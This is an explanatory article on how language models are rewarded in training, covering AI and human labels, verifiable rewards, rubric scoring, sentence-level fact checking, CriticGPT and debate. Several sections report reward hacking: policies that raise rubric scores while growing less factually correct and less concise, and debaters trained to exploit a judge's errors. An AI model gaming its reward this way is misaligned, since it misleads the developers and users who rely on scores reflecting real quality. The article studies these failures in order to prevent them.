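AI labels remove much of the error that varies from one human label to the next. A model doesn't get tired at the end of a shift or skim the last hundred answers, and a developer can cancel out its sensitivity to the order in which answers appear. A model that is accurate on the subject can also reject a well-written answer whose factual error an annotator would have missed.

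The preference for long, confident and agreeable answers is more likely to carry over to AI labels, because AI judges have usually been trained on human preferences. It may also become harder to notice, because a single model has the same bias on every pair it labels, and there is no disagreement between labelers to reveal it. Using several models helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and models trained on similar data may well make the same ones.

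AI labels can also remove disagreement that reflects real differences in what people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one. Human labels would give the brief answer a score advantage of 0.41. A judge that has learned what most people like might choose the brief answer with 95% confidence every time, raising the advantage to 2.9. With a drift penalty of 1 and a starting model that writes both kinds equally often, a policy trained on human labels would give the detailed answer 40% of the time, compared with 5% for one trained on the judge's labels. The judge would still get a perfect score in a test against majority votes, because it chose the majority's answer in every pair.

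## Rewarding checked correctness, and helping people to check

Human and AI labels both record which answer a judge preferred. Developers who want to reward correctness instead can check the answer itself or help the judge find mistakes in it.

### Answers a program can check

With a verifiable reward, a program replaces the judge. It compares a maths answer with the known one, runs code on a set of tests, or checks that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. Confident wording, flattery and length don't increase the reward, because the program doesn't assess them.

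However, the reward is only as good as the check. Tests cover a small part of the inputs a program might receive. If a bug affects 5% of inputs, ten random tests will miss it about 60% of the time, and a hundred will miss it 0.6% of the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. They used CodeContests+, a set of contest problems with new tests written by language models, partly so that fewer wrong programs would pass.

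A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning. On a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and the reward then reinforces whatever reasoning led to that answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that penalises unsound steps in maths solutions even when the final answer is correct. A proof checker avoids the problem because it examines every step, though it can't verify that the formal statement matches the intended question.

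A rising test score does not prove that the reward was sound. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models improved substantially even under spurious rewards.

### Scoring against a list of criteria

For requests without an answer key, developers can use a rubric, which divides the judgement into criteria that a language model marks as met or not met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a verifiable reward as a rubric with a single criterion and extends it to questions that need several.

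One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The table shows a shortened rubric for this question, with the weight the team gave each type of criterion. Doses are in milliequivalents (mEq).

| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
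| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, which gives 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of acidity | Optional | 0.3 |
| Warns about correcting too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, which is 5.3 here. Suppose an answer correctly calculates 780 mEq from the patient's figures but recommends giving it all at once. A lenient judge would find that it meets three criteria with a combined weight of 2.4, so it would score 0.45, although that is more than five times the recommended dose. The team also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall.

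Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using reference answers as a guide. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on each set. The medical model scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on a judge's unaided scores on HealthBench, which grades answers to clinical conversations against physicians' rubrics. The science model gained 7% on GPQA-Diamond, where answers are multiple-choice and either right or wrong.

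In a smaller experiment, they varied what the judge had to work with during training:

| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and the policy's answer | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points, and together they added 12. Models wrote rubrics as useful as people's if they had a good answer to start from. In another test, removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are poor at anticipating how an answer will go wrong.

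### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues at the same company, including Gunjal, later tested whether policies trained on rubrics really improve. They trained a Qwen model of the same size against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini had also been the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' marks.

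At regular intervals, the team measured the share of a judge's newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was only on the right topic, but the weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors.

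A better judge reduced the problem but could not make up for an incomplete rubric. Checkers preferred the trained policy's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

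The checkers are also language models and may miss the same errors as the judges. But AI judges have often favoured longer answers, so bias does not easily explain their preference for the shorter ones. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern on HealthBench, which casts some doubt on the earlier gains there, though not on the smaller gain in multiple-choice accuracy.

Developers can limit the damage by stopping training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt. Once the gap between the two stops shrinking, the policy has probably learned what it can from the rubric. This measure closely tracked the checkers' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) without needing an outside judge. *Rubric Dropout* instead removes random criteria at each training step, so the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. Removing criteria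 can't add missing penalties, so gaps in the rubric call for something like *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs rubrics before training begins.

### Judging one sentence at a time

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which sentence was wrong. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to judge each sentence separately. It first decides whether the sentence matches the supporting documents, then reasons about what that implies, and finally decides whether the sentence is true.

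The reward model needs these steps because a sentence can match its source and still be false. In the paper's example, a document correctly gives 1949 as the publication date of the novel *1984*, and an answer states that George Orwell wrote it in 1949. According to the paper, Orwell wrote the book in 1948.

Annotators labelled about 93,000 sentences from answers to search queries and judged 13% of them incorrect. Unlike most of the annotators discussed above, they could look things up. The team used F1 to measure how well reward models found the incorrect sentences. F1 is high only if a model flags most of the errors and few correct sentences. The new model scored 0.34, compared with 0.32 for one trained only on whether each sentence was correct and 0.26 for one that scored whole answers. Flagging every sentence would have scored about 0.22, so even the best model detected errors poorly.

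As a training signal, it worked best alongside a reward model for preferences. The table shows how many answers GPT-4.1 judged to have no incorrect sentences.

| Reward used in training | 94 difficult search queries | 100 questions from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48 | 66 |
| Preferences only | 53 | 76 |
| Sentence-level correctness only | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

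Ma and colleagues kept the preference model because a short answer can be entirely correct and still of little use.

### Models that point out mistakes

If a program can't check an answer, a developer can show the human judge a list of possible errors. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write critiques that list possible errors in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one, so that they knew what a good critique should find. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code, and the team trained CriticGPT on these rankings with RLHF.

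CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who typically spent 50 minutes on a review. The team also trained classifiers to detect altered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial points much more often than people did. Longer critiques tended to include more real bugs and more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT produced by itself. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that contractors preferred critiques written with CriticGPT's help to those written without it 60% of the time, where 50% would have meant no benefit.

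The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second annotators rated these answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had flagged something. The results still suggest that annotators had missed serious errors in the training data.

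On difficult contest problems, critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the working program from a pair within 20 minutes. McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on labels collected with the critic's help, so they could not show that better reviews produce a better chatbot. They also warned that critics might introduce consistent biases.

OpenAI's later code reviewer can search a whole codebase and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. By their reasoning, a comment is worth making when

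P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes, the reviewer should comment whenever its estimated chance of being correct is above about 21%. The team takes the opposite approach with the automatic checks used in training, accepting false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible.

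Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of an AI reviewer's comments. A change doesn't prove that a comment was right, but programmers would be unlikely to act on half of a useless tool's comments. However, the same underlying model writes and reviews much of the code, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. When the team gave the reviewer less computing power, its accuracy fell faster on code written by the model than on code written by people.

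### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. The method relies on falsehoods being harder to defend than to expose. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested it on questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters, who could read the story, argued for three rounds before a judge who could not. A tool marked which of their quotations matched the text. The team compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

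| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When the team selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. This is encouraging for training, which also selects for persuasion. But the quotations gave the judges evidence they would otherwise have lacked, so the experiment can't show whether debate helps judges who can already see all the evidence.

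#### Smaller gains and null results

Later results depend heavily on what the help is compared with. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which extra help gave people no overall advantage over consulting a capable model. Unlike Khan and colleagues' consultant, that model could argue for its own answer, so it was harder to improve on. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) again used a consultant that was wrong half the time. Debate did better than this consultant, and people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate.

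Elasky and colleagues used the harder comparison on programming and logic problems, where the judge could see the whole task. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two pairings.

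The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so most of it came from a single critique, similar to those CriticGPT writes.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had judges assess claims about ten little-known technologies. About half the judges started from a false belief. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gap between the two final figures is small enough to be due to chance, and 57.6% is not far above guessing. Weighting several people's votes by their confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%.

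Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. This inconsistency is a serious problem for using debate in training, because people can't judge enough debates to score every attempt and AI judges would have to score the rest.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that true claims are naturally easier to argue for. When people were unsure of an answer, models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. The study tested conversations with a model, so an opposing debater might still have exposed the false claims.

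Researchers have nevertheless begun to train models with debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the proposer replies before an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking (where a policy raises its score without doing the task better) than ordinary AI feedback does. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training made a model more accurate at maths but taught the debaters to exploit the judge's errors.

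### What still depends on preference

Elasky and colleagues name creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as areas where developers still rely heavily on ratings from people or AI models. Running an experiment eventually shows whether its design was good, but this takes far too long to use for scoring thousands of training attempts. A poem has no such test, because its quality lies largely in how readers respond to it. The same is true of an answer's tone and level of detail. Debate doesn't help with poems, tone or detail, because they have no single correct answer.

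For many ordinary requests, a program can check only part of the answer. It can confirm that the trains in a travel plan exist, but only the traveller can judge whether the days are too full. Rubrics depend on preference too, because someone has to choose the weights. In the bicarbonate example, a warning about correcting too quickly counts for almost as much as recommending the right dose, and no medical fact determines that ratio.
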